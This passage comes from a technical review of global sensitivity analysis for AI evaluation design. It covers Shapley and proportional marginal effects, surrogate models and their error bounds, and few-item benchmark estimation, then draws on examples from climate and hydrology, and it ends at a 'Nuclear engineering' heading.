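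For dependent inputs, these algorithms need conditional sampling, which means drawing the remaining factors from their distribution given the ones already fixed. This is difficult for many physical simulators but easy for an evaluation with a finite list of configurations and stated probabilities, because the analyst can draw from the entries that match the fixed factors. Lecture slides by Bachoc describe a method for existing data that uses the most similar recorded runs in place of new conditional samples. With a complete grid, the analyst needs neither method and can compute all the Shapley effects from the average score and probability of each configuration.

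Run-to-run noise can also distort Shapley effects. Song and colleagues' algorithm works from the variance that remains when some factors are fixed. This gives the same answer as working from the variance explained when there is no noise, but noise of variance σ² adds σ²/k to the variance attributed to each of the k factors. For 100-item runs of the worked example, the prompt's Shapley effect would rise from 0.05 to 0.11, and a factor with no effect would also receive a positive share. The evaluator should therefore subtract the noise variance first, as with total-order indices.

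### Credit for factors that do nothing

The main objection to Shapley effects is that they can assign variance to a factor that doesn't affect the output. If the output equals X1, the unused input X2 receives a share of ρ²/2, where ρ is its correlation with X1. Suppose a strong scaffold usually comes with a status display, the correlation between the two is 0.9, and only the scaffold affects the score. The display still receives about 40% of the variance. A developer who read this as a causal effect might add the display to a weak scaffold, which wouldn't improve the score.

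Defenders can reply that importance has several meanings. Owen (2022), in *Variable importance and explainable AI*, distinguishes a variable that causes the outcome, one that changes a model's calculated output, and one whose omission makes predictions worse. The display is important in the last sense, because it would help predict the score if a leaderboard recorded the display but not the scaffold.

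Iooss and Prieur add that an analyst can still fix an input whose Shapley effect is close to zero, because such a small effect rules out a notable contribution through interaction or correlation. In the weld study, they fixed three inputs whose effects were each below 3%. The variance fell by 5.3%, close to the three effects' sum of about 6%. But those three inputs were independent of all the others, so the test provides little evidence about fixing correlated ones. The argument is also weaker when many inputs are linked. Ten settings that always change together each receive a tenth of their joint effect and can all look minor.

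The reply works for an analyst who wants to predict scores, but not for one who wants to know what to change, because a high Shapley effect is not evidence that changing the factor would change the score.

### Proportional marginal effects

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative to Shapley effects that assigns zero to unused inputs, provided that no input is an exact function of the others. Shapley effects weight every ordering of the inputs equally, while proportional marginal effects weight the orderings so that inputs with larger total-order indices receive more of the shared variance. When only two inputs are linked and neither interacts with the rest, the method divides their joint variance in proportion to their total-order indices. In the status display example, the display's total-order index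 is zero, so its share is zero.

In the worked example, the ratio is 33.28 to 16, which gives shares of 0.64 for the scaffold and 0.31 for the budget. The corresponding Shapley effects are 0.58 and 0.37. Proportional marginal effects are calculated from the same runs as Shapley effects, so Herin and colleagues recommend reporting both. They also tested both on a robot arm with eight strongly correlated inputs, using 2,000 existing runs. The length of the first segment ranked highest on both measures, with a Shapley effect of 35% and a proportional marginal effect of 48%. They describe their testing as limited and call for harder cases.

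The ratio in the worked example stays the same at every correlation below 1, but very few runs support it when the correlation is close to 1. At a correlation of 0.99, the scaffold and budget differ in only one run in 200, and the estimated ratio depends entirely on those runs. At a correlation of 1, both total-order indices are zero, so the ratio is undefined.

Noise raises total-order estimates above zero, which can also undo the method's main advantage. If the noise variance were a tenth of the scaffold's contribution and the correlation were 0.9, the method would assign the useless display about a quarter of the variance instead of none.

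A zero share also does not settle causal questions in general. If a leaderboard lists the display but omits the scaffold, every measure discussed here will attribute the scaffold's effect to the display.

### An experiment that breaks the correlation

The evaluator can solve this problem directly by running the rare combinations. In the worked example, they would run the strong scaffold with the small budget and the weak scaffold with the large budget as often as the other two pairings. Scaffold and budget would then be independent by design, and the evaluator could compare average scores to see the effect of changing each one. Recording an irrelevant status display would do no harm, as long as the evaluator also varied it separately from the scaffold.

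A balanced design also needs fewer runs than sampling from ordinary use. A correlation of ρ between two inputs multiplies the variance of their estimated separate effects by 1/(1 − ρ²). To match the precision of a balanced design, an evaluator would need about 1.6 times as many runs at a correlation of 0.6, 5 times as many at 0.9, and 50 times as many at 0.99.

An evaluator who balances the runs can still account for correlation in real use by reweighting the average scores to match how often people use each configuration. The evaluator can then report both the effect of changing the scaffold and how much scaffolds contribute to the variation users see.

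This approach requires access to the scaffolds and the ability to run them in unusual combinations, which an outside tester may not have. When some combinations are impossible, the evaluator can still analyse complete blocks, in which every combination can be run. Suppose there are three models and four scaffolds, but two scaffolds support only the first model. Running the other two scaffolds with all three models shows how those scaffolds and models interact, and running all four scaffolds with the first model allows a fair comparison between scaffolds. Together, these blocks need eight of the 12 combinations. The evaluator cannot measure how the two restricted scaffolds would perform with the other models until someone adapts them.

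## Surrogate models

A surrogate model, or emulator, is a statistical approximation of a simulator or evaluation that takes much less compute to run. The analyst fits it to a limited number of real runs and then uses it to compute sensitivity indices in seconds, as Iooss and Prieur did in their weld study. Surrogates save the most runs when the output is smooth and free of noise. They save fewer in AI evaluations, where scores are noisy and often depend on categorical choices. When every factor has two levels, a plain grid can work as well as a surrogate.

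### From runs to indices

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose a design that spreads the runs over the whole space. A common choice is a Latin hypercube, which cuts each numerical factor's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once.
2. Run the evaluation at each configuration in the design.
3. Fit the surrogate to the scores.
4. Compare the surrogate's predictions with runs that played no part in the fitting.
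5. Compute the indices on the surrogate, either from a formula or with the two-matrix design. Since each evaluation of the surrogate is nearly free, N can be 100,000.
6. Work out how far the surrogate's own error could have moved the indices.

Analysts are most tempted to skip the fourth and sixth steps. Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, warn that the fifth step gives the indices of the surrogate, which match those of the real system only if the surrogate is accurate. A close fit to the original runs is no evidence of accuracy, because a surrogate with as many adjustable coefficients as runs fits them perfectly, including their noise.

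The usual measure of accuracy is Q², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error on held-out runs to the variance of the scores. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the average. When there are too few runs to set any aside, the analyst can leave out one run at a time, refit the surrogate to the rest and predict the missing score.

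### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the unknown score function as a random draw from a family of functions in which similar configurations tend to have similar scores. The kernel specifies how the similarity between scores depends on the distance between configurations. A common kernel for numerical factors is

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−½ · Σ (xj − x′j)² / ℓj²)

where s² is the variance of the function and ℓj is the length scale of factor j. Two configurations that differ by one length scale in one factor have a correlation of 0.61. A very long length scale means that the factor hardly matters over its range. This kernel produces extremely smooth functions, which Le Gratiet and colleagues note can be unrealistic, and the Matérn family of kernels allows rougher ones. A rougher kernel is the safer choice for evaluations, where a score can jump once the token budget is large enough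 to finish a typical task.

Categorical factors need a different term, because there is no distance between two scaffolds. The simplest option multiplies the kernel by 1 if two configurations share a scaffold and by a correlation ρ if they do not. Using one ρ for every pair assumes that all scaffolds are equally alike. Separate correlations would let similar scaffolds share more information, but four scaffolds would need six correlations, and a small design has few runs to estimate each one. Under either option, the prediction for a scaffold that nobody ran is only a blend of the other scaffolds' scores, with a wide margin of error.

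Given the observed scores y, the prediction for a new configuration x has the following mean and variance:

m(x) = μ + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − μ)

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

μ is the overall average, K contains the kernel values between all pairs of runs, k(x) contains those between x and each run, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the variance of the run-to-run noise. For simplicity, these formulas treat μ as known. Suppose the average is 60, the variance s² is 65, and the evaluator has run one configuration, which scored 75.

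| Configuration to predict | Prediction without noise | Prediction with a noise variance of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| The one already run | 75 ± 0 | 71.1 ± 4.1 |
| One with a correlation of 0.5 to it | 67.5 ± 7.0 | 65.5 ± 7.3 |
| One with no correlation to it | 60 ± 8.1 | 60 ± 8.1 |

The margins are one standard deviation. A surrogate without a noise term passes exactly through the observed score, while one with a noise term treats part of the high score as luck and pulls the estimate towards the average. The noise variance can differ from run to run, so an evaluator can combine runs of 100 items with runs of 20, which have about five times the noise variance.

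The analyst estimates the length scales and variances from the runs, usually by maximum likelihood or cross-validation. This is difficult with only one run per configuration, because erratic scores could mean either large noise or a short length scale. Rerunning some configurations helps distinguish the two.

The predicted variance also helps in choosing the next run. Le Gratiet and colleagues say the most common rule is to run the configuration with the largest variance, which would be the uncorrelated one in the table, but they consider this rule inefficient. An alternative in the R package *sensitivity* chooses runs to reduce the uncertainty in the sensitivity index. When there is noise, the candidates should include configurations that have already been run.

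A Gaussian process can yield indices in two ways. The first treats the mean prediction m(x) as the true function, which is simple but can bias the indices and gives no margin of error. The second draws many complete functions from the fitted process, all consistent with the observed runs, and computes the indices for each. The spread of the results shows how much uncertainty the surrogate adds. It covers only the uncertainty that the fitted process represents, so a kernel that is too smooth will produce margins that are too narrow.

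### Polynomial chaos expansions

A polynomial chaos expansion represents the score as a weighted sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1 under the chosen input distribution. The polynomials are Legendre for uniform inputs and Hermite for normally distributed inputs. The variance of the sum equals the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant term, so the coefficients give the Sobol indices without further sampling.

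The worked example is already an expansion of this kind, because X1, X2, X3 and the product X2·X3 are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. Squaring its coefficients (2, 6, 3 and 4) gives the same variances as before (4, 36, 9 and 16).

With one run of each of the eight configurations, a noise variance of 23 gives every coefficient a standard error of √(23/8), or about 1.7 points. The scaffold's coefficient of 6 is 3.5 standard errors from zero and easy to detect. A test at two standard errors would usually detect the interaction, whose coefficient of 4 is 2.4 standard errors from zero. It would often miss the budget and usually miss the prompt, whose coefficient is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Detecting the prompt about four times in five would take six runs of each configuration, or 48 in all. Noise also adds 2.9 on average to every squared coefficient, so the analyst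 should subtract that amount before computing the indices.

The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of factors. With d numerical factors and polynomials up to degree p, there are (d + p)!/(d!·p!) terms, each with its own coefficient. Eight factors give 45 terms at degree two and 165 at degree three. Le Gratiet and colleagues recommend two to three runs per term, so degree three would take 330 to 495 runs. When most coefficients are close to zero, algorithms that select only the important terms can work with fewer runs.

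Two-level factors, coded as −1 or +1, need fewer terms because their squares always equal 1 and higher powers add nothing. A model with eight such factors has 37 terms, counting the constant, the eight separate effects and the 28 pairwise interactions. A factor with four unordered levels, such as a choice of scaffold, needs three terms for its separate effect.

### How surrogate error affects the indices

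Researchers knew the link between a surrogate's accuracy and the accuracy of its indices mostly from experience until Panin (2019) derived an explicit limit in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*. Let e be the root-mean-square difference between the surrogate and the true function, divided by the standard deviation of the output. The error in any first-order or total-order index is at most e, or at most e² if the true index is zero. Without noise, e² equals 1 − Q², so the held-out check gives both limits directly.

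| Q² | Largest possible error in any index | Largest estimate for a factor with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The limits hold for any type of surrogate and any design. They can also be used for screening, since a factor with a total-order estimate above e² must have some effect. Panin shows that the general limit is attainable, so it can't be tightened without further assumptions, though actual errors are often much smaller.

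Le Gratiet and colleagues measured errors on functions with known indices, repeating each test with 100 different designs. On the test function from SciPy's manual, polynomial chaos was accurate with 60 runs and the Gaussian process with 100, compared with 5,120 runs for the two-matrix design. On a function with 15 inputs, only a few of which mattered, both methods used 100 runs to estimate the largest index, 0.60, with a typical error of about 0.035.

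A function with 20 inputs and many interactions was harder. Its largest first-order index was 0.150. With 100 runs, the median estimate of this index was 0.192 for polynomial chaos and 0.127 for the Gaussian process. With 500 runs, the estimates improved to 0.160 and 0.143. Le Gratiet and colleagues also list typical errors for this function, but the medians are safer to rely on because one of the listed errors is 1.24, which is impossible for an index between 0 and 1. The Gaussian process had an advantage because the analysts gave it more prior information about the function's shape.

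None of these functions had noise. Noise causes two further problems, the first of which is that it makes the surrogate look less accurate than it is. In the worked example, even a perfect surrogate would have a held-out Q² of only 0.74, because noise accounts for 23 of the 88 squared points of variance in single runs. The analyst should subtract the noise variance from the held-out error before applying the limits, but this takes many held-out runs. Suppose the surrogate's own mean squared error is 6.5, a tenth of the true variance of 65. The expected held-out error is then 29.5, and with 20 held-out runs its standard error is about 9, which is larger than the 6.5 the analyst is trying to estimate.

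The second problem is that noise makes the error fall more slowly as runs are added. In Panin's analysis, how fast the guaranteed squared error of an index falls depends on the number of factors and the function's smoothness p, roughly the number of times it can be differentiated. With eight factors and p = 16, the best rate is close to n⁻⁴ without noise, where n is the number of runs, and n⁻⁰·⁸ with noise. Even for very smooth functions, the rate with noise is never faster than n⁻¹, the rate of random sampling. For noisy evaluations, the advantage of a surrogate is that it uses every run to estimate every effect, but a balanced grid does this too.

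As with a complete grid, the analyst can recompute the indices for a different input distribution without new runs, but the surrogate may be less accurate under that distribution. If the original design used the large token budget in 50% of runs and users choose it 90% of the time, the surrogate's root-mean-square error in points can rise by at most 34%. This limit grows without bound as the new distribution moves into regions where the design had few runs.

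### Ten runs per factor

A widely used rule of thumb sets the number of simulator runs for a first surrogate at ten times the number of inputs. Loeppky, Sacks and Welch (2009), in *Choosing the Sample Size of a Computer Experiment*, tested it for Gaussian processes on noise-free simulators with smooth outputs. The rule worked well for a four-input model of protein signalling in yeast. A surrogate built from 40 runs had a typical prediction error of 2.8% of the output's range, and another 40 runs halved that error.

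They found that the difficulty of a problem depends less on the number of inputs than on total sensitivity. This is a sum with one term per input, and each term is large when the output changes quickly along that input. When the total was 10 or less, ten runs per input usually kept the typical error to about 10% of the output's range. When it was 20 or more and spread over many inputs, ten runs per input gave poor predictions, and adding runs barely helped. With 15 inputs and a total of 20, halving the error took about eight times as many runs. Problems with a high total were manageable when most of the sensitivity came from a few inputs.

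For a model of Arctic sea ice with 13 inputs, surrogates built from 69 successful runs had typical errors below 10% of the range for all four outputs, but the worst errors for two outputs were about half the range. With 157 runs, those worst errors were still 45% and 49%. Twelve of the 81 runs in the first design had failed, which Loeppky and colleagues took as a sign of erratic behaviour in part of the input space. If an AI agent crashes in some configurations, a surrogate will probably have large errors there too.

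Harari, Bingham and colleagues (2018), in *Computer Experiments*, object that the rule rests on strong assumptions that users often overlook. For 20 inputs it gives 200 runs, too few to estimate even a linear model with 20 separate effects and 190 pairwise interactions. They instead calculate the number of runs from the expected roughness of the function and the desired accuracy. For the yeast model, 21 runs could be enough in principle, though they advise adding a few. A rougher function, also with four inputs, needs at least 112 runs for the same accuracy, while the rule gives 40.

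The 10% target is also too loose for precise indices. In the worked example, where scores range over 24 points, it allows a typical error of 2.4 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of 8 gives an e of 0.30, so Panin's limit allows an index to be off by up to 0.30, although a factor with no effect could receive an index of at most 0.09. A surrogate that only just meets the target is therefore accurate enough to identify strong factors, but not to guarantee a precise estimate of their strength.

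### What each method costs

The table compares methods for an evaluation with eight factors. The running times assume that each run consists of 100 ten-minute agent tasks performed one after another.

| Method | Runs | Running time | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-matrix design, N = 1,000 | 10,000 | 19 years | First-order and total-order indices for any function, however rough |
| Shapley effects by Goda's algorithm, N = 1,000 | 9,000 | 17 years | Shares that add up to 1, for independent factors |
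| Moment-independent measures on a random sample | 200 to 2,000 | 5 months to 4 years | Effects on the whole distribution of outputs |
| Complete two-level grid | 256 | 6 months | Every separate effect and interaction, but only between the two chosen levels |
| Morris screening, ten trajectories | 90 | 2 months | A ranking of factors and signs of interaction or curvature, but no shares of variance |
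| Surrogate, ten runs per factor | 80 | 8 weeks | Approximate indices and predictions for untested configurations, if the function is smooth |

None of these figures includes reruns. When scores are noisy, the two-matrix design and Morris screening need at least some reruns to correct their bias, and the surrogate needs them to distinguish noise from roughness.

Counting runs also overstates how much evaluation the grid requires. With the noise in the worked example, precision depends on the total number of graded answers. Eighty runs of 100 items produce 8,000 answers and, in a balanced design, give each coefficient a standard error of 0.54 points. A grid of 256 configurations with only 31 items each gives about the same number of answers and the same standard error. The grid also measures every interaction, whereas a surrogate fitted to 80 runs relies on the assumption that most of the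 complicated ones are zero. When configurations take little work to set up and every factor has two levels, the grid is the better use of the same number of graded answers.

The two-matrix design cannot be cut to one item per run, because it squares differences between single runs before averaging them. Its 10,000 runs would then produce only 10,000 answers, but the standard error of a total-order index would exceed 1.

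Surrogates are more useful when several factors are numerical. A token budget that can range from ten thousand to a million has no obvious two levels to test, and a grid of five budgets, five time limits and five temperatures has 125 configurations before it includes prompts or scaffolds. A surrogate can estimate results for values between those tested. Surrogates also suit evaluations in which each configuration takes days to set up, because the effort then depends more on the number of configurations than on the number of answers.

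### Surrogates of language-model training

The largest surrogates for language models predict the results of training choices rather than evaluation choices. *BoLT* (Chew, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for optimisation methods, built from more than 22,000 real evaluations of language models. One pair of surrogates covers fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on mathematics problems. The inputs include the learning rate, batch size, number of training tokens and a categorical choice of which parts of the model to adjust. Another surrogate covers the mixture of training data. All are neural networks, and Chew and colleagues tested them on configurations spread evenly over the input space.

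| Surrogate | Score predicted | Training observations | Held-out rank correlation | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 8-billion-parameter model | Mathematics | 8,513 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Fine-tuning, 4-billion-parameter model | Mathematics | 7,970 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Data mixture | Instruction following | 5,931 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Data mixture | Mathematics | 5,931 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Data mixture | Programming | 5,931 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

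The held-out R² is the same quantity as Q², so Panin's limit would allow index errors of up to 0.27 for the best of these surrogates and 0.60 for the worst. The true limits are lower because some of the unexplained variance is noise in the test scores. The fine-tuning surrogates used about 100 times as many observations as the 80 that the rule of thumb suggests for eight inputs, though many of those observations came from different stages of the same training run. An evaluator with only 80 runs therefore probably won't get a near-perfect fit.

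The surrogates were also worse at ranking good configurations than at separating good from bad. Among the top quarter of configurations, the rank correlation was about 0.80 for the larger model and 0.63 for the smaller one. Some decline is inevitable because scores within the top quarter are close together. An evaluator who wants to find the upper limit of a model's ability needs this part of the ranking, so they should rerun the most promising configurations instead of relying on the predictions.

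Chew and colleagues checked whether their surrogates lead to the same conclusions as real training. They ran several optimisation methods on the surrogates and with real training, with five repetitions of 50 steps each. The two sets of method rankings largely agreed after about 30 steps for fine-tuning and 20 for data mixtures. This supports using the benchmark to compare optimisation methods, as intended, but does not test sensitivity indices.

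One study scored 5,014 prompts on mathematics problems and published the table of scores instead of fitting a surrogate for others to use, because a point between two prompts in a numerical representation of their meaning does not correspond to any text. Most standard search methods based on Gaussian processes did no better on this table than picking prompts at random. Searching only near good prompts worked much better, so a prompt's score does give some information about the scores of nearby prompts. One prompt that asked for only the final answer scored 37%, while another that asked for a concise, technical style scored 81%. A surrogate that treats prompts as points in a smooth space could easily miss such differences.

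*ScAn-Bench* (2026) also models training, using over 1,000 runs each for language models and for models that connect images with text. Its best surrogates reached held-out rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. One hundred predictions for language models took 17 seconds on a CPU, while the corresponding training would have taken about 3,500 hours on a GPU. For the image-and-text models, a separate surrogate predicts whether training will fail. Evaluators could likewise model the probability of a crash separately from the score of a completed run.

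### Predicting benchmark scores from few items

Another kind of surrogate reduces the computation per run rather than the number of runs. It uses earlier models' results to predict a new model's score on a whole benchmark, or on benchmarks the model has not been run on. *SimBA* (2025) selects a representative subset of datasets and predicts a model's scores on the rest. For models left out of the fitting, the prediction error fell as the subset grew, with diminishing returns.

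*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) randomly hid half of each model's known benchmark scores and predicted them from the other half. For 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the true score. That is accurate enough to show roughly where a model stands, but 15% of a score of 60 is 9 points, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

A surrogate's predictions for a new model depend on that model resembling older ones. In the random test, the surrogate had been fitted to other scores from the model being predicted and from its contemporaries. A new model with an unusual profile, such as strong programming but weak factual recall, might not follow the patterns the surrogate relies on. Fitting the surrogate to models released before a certain date and testing it on later ones would be a harder and more relevant test.

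In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) designed a method whose validity does not depend on this resemblance. They use the records of earlier models to estimate a few numbers describing the abilities each question requires and a few describing the abilities each model has. They then use these numbers to predict the probability that a model answers a question correctly. For a new model, the method starts from the average abilities of past models, picks the most informative questions, and updates its estimate after every answer.

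The final estimate adds a correction to the average prediction. Suppose the predictions for a new model average 70% over the benchmark, but the model scores 12 points lower than predicted on 200 randomly chosen questions. The corrected estimate is then 58%. When some questions are more likely to be chosen than others, the correction gives the likelier ones less weight. Poor predictions widen the margin of error but don't bias the estimate. In tests on two benchmark collections, the method matched the precision of random sampling with as few as one-fifth as many questions.

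Wu and colleagues point out that almost all earlier methods for estimating accuracy from few questions lack such a guarantee, and that starting values learned from past models may become inaccurate as models evolve. Their own guarantee is approximate and requires a reasonably large number of questions. It also treats the model's answer to each question as fixed, so the margin of error does not include the variation between full reruns.

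With the same correction, an evaluator could run a sensitivity analysis on a fraction of the items, by treating each configuration of prompt, scaffold and budget as a new model and estimating its score. The surrogate's predictions might be poor at first, because earlier records come mostly from standard configurations, and a new scaffold can change which tasks are hard. Without the correction, the surrogate would bias its estimates for every configuration towards the pattern in those records and understate the effects that the analysis is meant to measure.

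## The record in climate science, hydrology and nuclear engineering

Climate scientists, hydrologists and nuclear engineers have applied global sensitivity analysis to simulators that have dozens of uncertain inputs and can take most of a day to run. These studies show how much computation the methods require and how researchers have used the results, mainly to decide what to measure, calibrate or study next. They provide much less evidence that the simulators are accurate, because the analysts often had no real outcome to compare with the output.

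### Aerosols and the brightness of clouds

Aerosols are tiny particles suspended in the air. Cloud droplets form around some of them, and clouds with more droplets reflect more sunlight, so air pollution has offset part of the warming from greenhouse gases. In *The magnitude and causes of uncertainty in global model simulations*, Lee, Pringle and colleagues (2013) studied which inputs of a global aerosol model cause the most uncertainty in the number of particles that droplets can form around.

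Six aerosol experts, guided by a statistician, chose 37 parameters, such as emission rates and the sizes of emitted particles. After practising on questions with known answers, such as the distance from Leeds to London, they agreed on a range for each parameter that the true value was very unlikely to fall outside. A preliminary analysis eliminated nine parameters. Lee and colleagues then ran 168 simulations, six for each remaining parameter, and fitted a separate Gaussian process surrogate for every month and every cell of the model's global grid. They ran another 84 simulations to test the surrogates.

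Each simulated month took about 1.5 hours on 32 processor cores. A run needed three simulated months for the new settings to take effect and 12 for the analysis, or about 22 hours of computing. All 252 runs would take about eight months on 32 cores. The two-matrix design with N = 1,000 would have needed 30,000 runs, or 77 years. An AI evaluation with 100 ten-minute agent tasks takes about 17 hours if the tasks run one after another, which is similar to the time for one of these simulation runs.

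The uncertainty in particle numbers (one standard deviation) was about 30% over some oceans and 40% to 100% over most land. The sizes of emitted particles were among the most important inputs. Emissions mattered most near their sources, while processes such as the removal of particles from the air mattered more in remote regions.

These results are hard to match in AI evaluations because every run used the same recorded weather. Lee and colleagues explain that weather generated by the model would have added variation they could not trace to the parameters. An evaluator usually cannot remove a language model's run-to-run noise so completely, so six runs per factor may be too few for an AI evaluation.

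### When the output is a difference

In 2013, Carslaw, Lee and colleagues applied the same approach to a different output in *Large contribution of natural aerosols to uncertainty in indirect forcing*: the change in reflected sunlight since 1750 caused by aerosols' effect on cloud brightness. They ran the 168 parameter settings with both pre-industrial and present-day emissions. The estimate was −1.16 watts per square metre, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to −1.6, compared with a warming effect of about 1.7 from added carbon dioxide.

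Natural emissions, such as sulphur from volcanoes and ocean plankton, accounted for 45% of the variance, compared with 34% for emissions from human activity. Nearly all the natural emissions were the same in both periods, so they could not cause a change by themselves, but they determine how clean the air was in 1750. Extra particles brighten clouds much more in clean air than in polluted air. Off the coast of Chile, where the modelled particle concentration rose from 75 to 500 per cubic centimetre, cloud brightness was about 15 times more sensitive to particles in 1750 than in 2000. A small error in the starting point therefore has a large effect on the estimated change.

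Some parameters that strongly affected present-day particle numbers had little effect on the change since 1750. An uncertain removal rate, for example, alters particle numbers by a similar proportion in both periods, so much of the error cancels. The same could happen when an evaluator compares an older AI model with a newer one. A strict grader might lower both scores equally and leave the gap unchanged, while a scaffold that handicaps only the older model would exaggerate the improvement. A sensitivity analysis of the newer model's score alone would not show which factors affect the gap.

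Carslaw and colleagues also examined how much the result depended on their own choices. They varied industrial sulphur emissions from 40% below the standard value to 50% above it, a wide range compared with the latest inventories, so they probably understated the natural share. When they repeated the analysis for June with a baseline of 1850 instead of 1750, the share due to human emissions rose from 38% to 46%. Interactions between parameters generally accounted for less than 10% of the variance, so each parameter's rank depended little on the settings of the others.

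The study led to a recommendation to examine clean air, because better measurements of today's polluted air may not reduce the uncertainty much. In a University of Leeds press release about the study, *Climate change scientists must turn their attention to clean skies*, Carslaw said the ranking gave scientists "a clear path" to reducing the uncertainty. But nobody can now measure the emissions of 1750, and some of the uncertainty may be irreducible, according to the paper.

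The ranking also covered only the parameters that Lee and colleagues varied, which did not include the physical parameters of the surrounding atmosphere model. Regayre, Johnson and colleagues (2018) found that those parameters matter too, in *Aerosol and physical atmosphere model parameters are both important sources of uncertainty*. Carslaw, Lee and colleagues (2018) still described simulations of many climate phenomena as highly uncertain in *Climate Models Are Uncertain, but We Can Do Something About It*.

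### Dividing the uncertainty in climate projections

The aerosol studies varied parameters within one model. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, instead compared 15 climate models, each run under three scenarios for future emissions. They divided the variance of the 45 temperature projections into three parts:

total variance at time t = V + M(t) + S(t)

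V is internal variability, the natural fluctuation of the climate from year to year and decade to decade. M is model uncertainty, the spread in results across models given the same emissions. S is scenario uncertainty, which comes from not knowing future emissions.

1. Fit a smooth curve (a fourth-order polynomial) to each projection from 1950 to 2099.
2. Calculate the variance of the wiggles around each curve and average it over the models to get V.
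3. At each date, calculate the variance between the models' curves within each scenario and average it over the scenarios to get M.
4. Average the models' curves within each scenario and calculate the variance between those averages to get S.

Hawkins and Sutton also gave more weight to models that had reproduced recent warming well, though this made little difference. As an unweighted example, suppose one model predicts warming of 1.0°C under low emissions and 1.6°C under high emissions, while another predicts 2.0°C and 2.6°C. Model uncertainty (M) is then 0.25. The scenario averages are 1.5°C and 2.1°C, so scenario uncertainty (S) is 0.09. If internal variability (V) is 0.01, M accounts for 71% of the total variance, S for 26% and V for 3%.

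In the real projections, each source's share of the uncertainty changed with the time horizon. For the next decade, internal variability accounted for 40% to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty was the largest source almost everywhere, and by the ninth, scenario uncertainty was the largest over much of the globe. Hawkins and Sutton concluded that better climate science could in principle reduce most of the uncertainty about the next few decades, and they therefore argued for more investment in research.

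How uncertainty is divided among its sources depends heavily on the method. For projections 40 years ahead, Hawkins and Sutton estimated the uncertainty from internal variability at about 10% of the expected global warming. An earlier analysis by Cox and Stephenson, based on a much simpler climate model, put it at about 40%.

Separating natural fluctuations from a trend is difficult with only one run per model, because a smooth curve fitted to that run can include slow fluctuations in the trend. Lehner, Deser and colleagues, including Hawkins, tested the original method in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020). They used existing runs of seven climate models, with 16 to 100 runs per model, each from different starting conditions. Averaging a model's runs gives its trend without a fitted curve, and the differences between runs show its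 internal variability. The potential error of the original method was below 20% for global averages but reached 50% for some regional results, such as temperature in the British Isles or rainfall in the Sahel.

Lehner and colleagues also discuss two problems that extra runs cannot solve. Nobody has assigned probabilities to the emissions scenarios, so an average over them is not a best estimate. The available models are also an "ensemble of opportunity", meaning whatever research centres happened to build rather than a sample from a defined population. Newer models disagreed more than the previous generation, so model uncertainty grew as the science advanced. A public leaderboard of AI systems is also an ensemble of opportunity, because it contains whatever scaffolds developers chose to submit.

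Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge a more basic limit in that they measured the spread of the predictions and not their errors. If all 15 models shared a mistake, their predictions could agree closely and still be wrong.

### Watershed models and equifinality

Hydrologists use sensitivity analysis largely to decide which parameters to adjust when fitting a model to daily gauge records of a river's flow. *Sobol' sensitivity analysis of a complex environmental model* (Nossent, Elsen and Bauwens, 2011) analyzes a model of the Kleine Nete, a river in Belgium, built with the widely used watershed simulator SWAT. It estimates first-order, second-order and total-order indices for 26 parameters, with bootstrapped confidence intervals. At most nine parameters were needed to represent the variation in the model's output adequately. The most important one determines how much rainfall runs off the land surface.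 Only three pairs of parameters interacted significantly.

Nossent and colleagues found that the ranking by total-order index settled relatively quickly, but such analyses can still require many runs. *A two-step global sensitivity analysis of a SWAT model* (Khorashadi Zadeh, Nossent and colleagues, 2015) used 135,000 simulations to estimate total-order indices. A screening method much like Morris's gave a similar ranking, so the paper recommended screening first to reduce the computation. If each run of an agent evaluation took 17 hours, 135,000 runs done one after another would take more than 250 years.

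Sensitivity results may also not carry over to other conditions. *Effects of climate objective function and sample size* notes that the results for a hydrological model such as SWAT can change with the weather data, the sampling and the measure of fit between simulated and observed flow. The corresponding choices in an AI evaluation are the test items, the configurations sampled and the scoring rule.

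Many different parameter sets can fit a river's records equally well, a problem the hydrologist Keith Beven called equifinality. In an invented example, a share s of the rain gets past the trees to the soil, and a share d of that water drains into the river, so the flow is s × d × rainfall. If the river carries 20 millimetres of every 100 that fall, s = 0.5 and d = 0.4 fit perfectly, but so do s = 0.8 and d = 0.25. No amount of flow data can distinguish between them. The choice matters if someone cuts down the forest. All the rain then reaches the soil, so s becomes 1, and the first set predicts a flow of 40 millimetres while the second predicts 25.

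Sensitivity analysis does not solve this problem, because s and d both strongly affect the flow and would both have large sensitivity indices, even though the records determine only their product. Beven instead kept every parameter set that fits acceptably and reported the range of their predictions, which here would span at least 25 to 40 millimetres.

AI evaluations can have the same ambiguity. Suppose an agent completes 45% of its tasks. The model might produce correct solutions to 90% of them, with a scaffold that carries out only half of those solutions correctly. Or it might produce correct solutions to 50%, with a scaffold that carries out 90% of those correctly. With a perfect scaffold, the first model would score 90% and the second 50%. For a safety test, this difference could matter far more than the original score. An evaluator can investigate by changing the scaffold and rerunning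 the tasks, whereas a hydrologist cannot rerun last year's rain over a different landscape.

### Nuclear engineering

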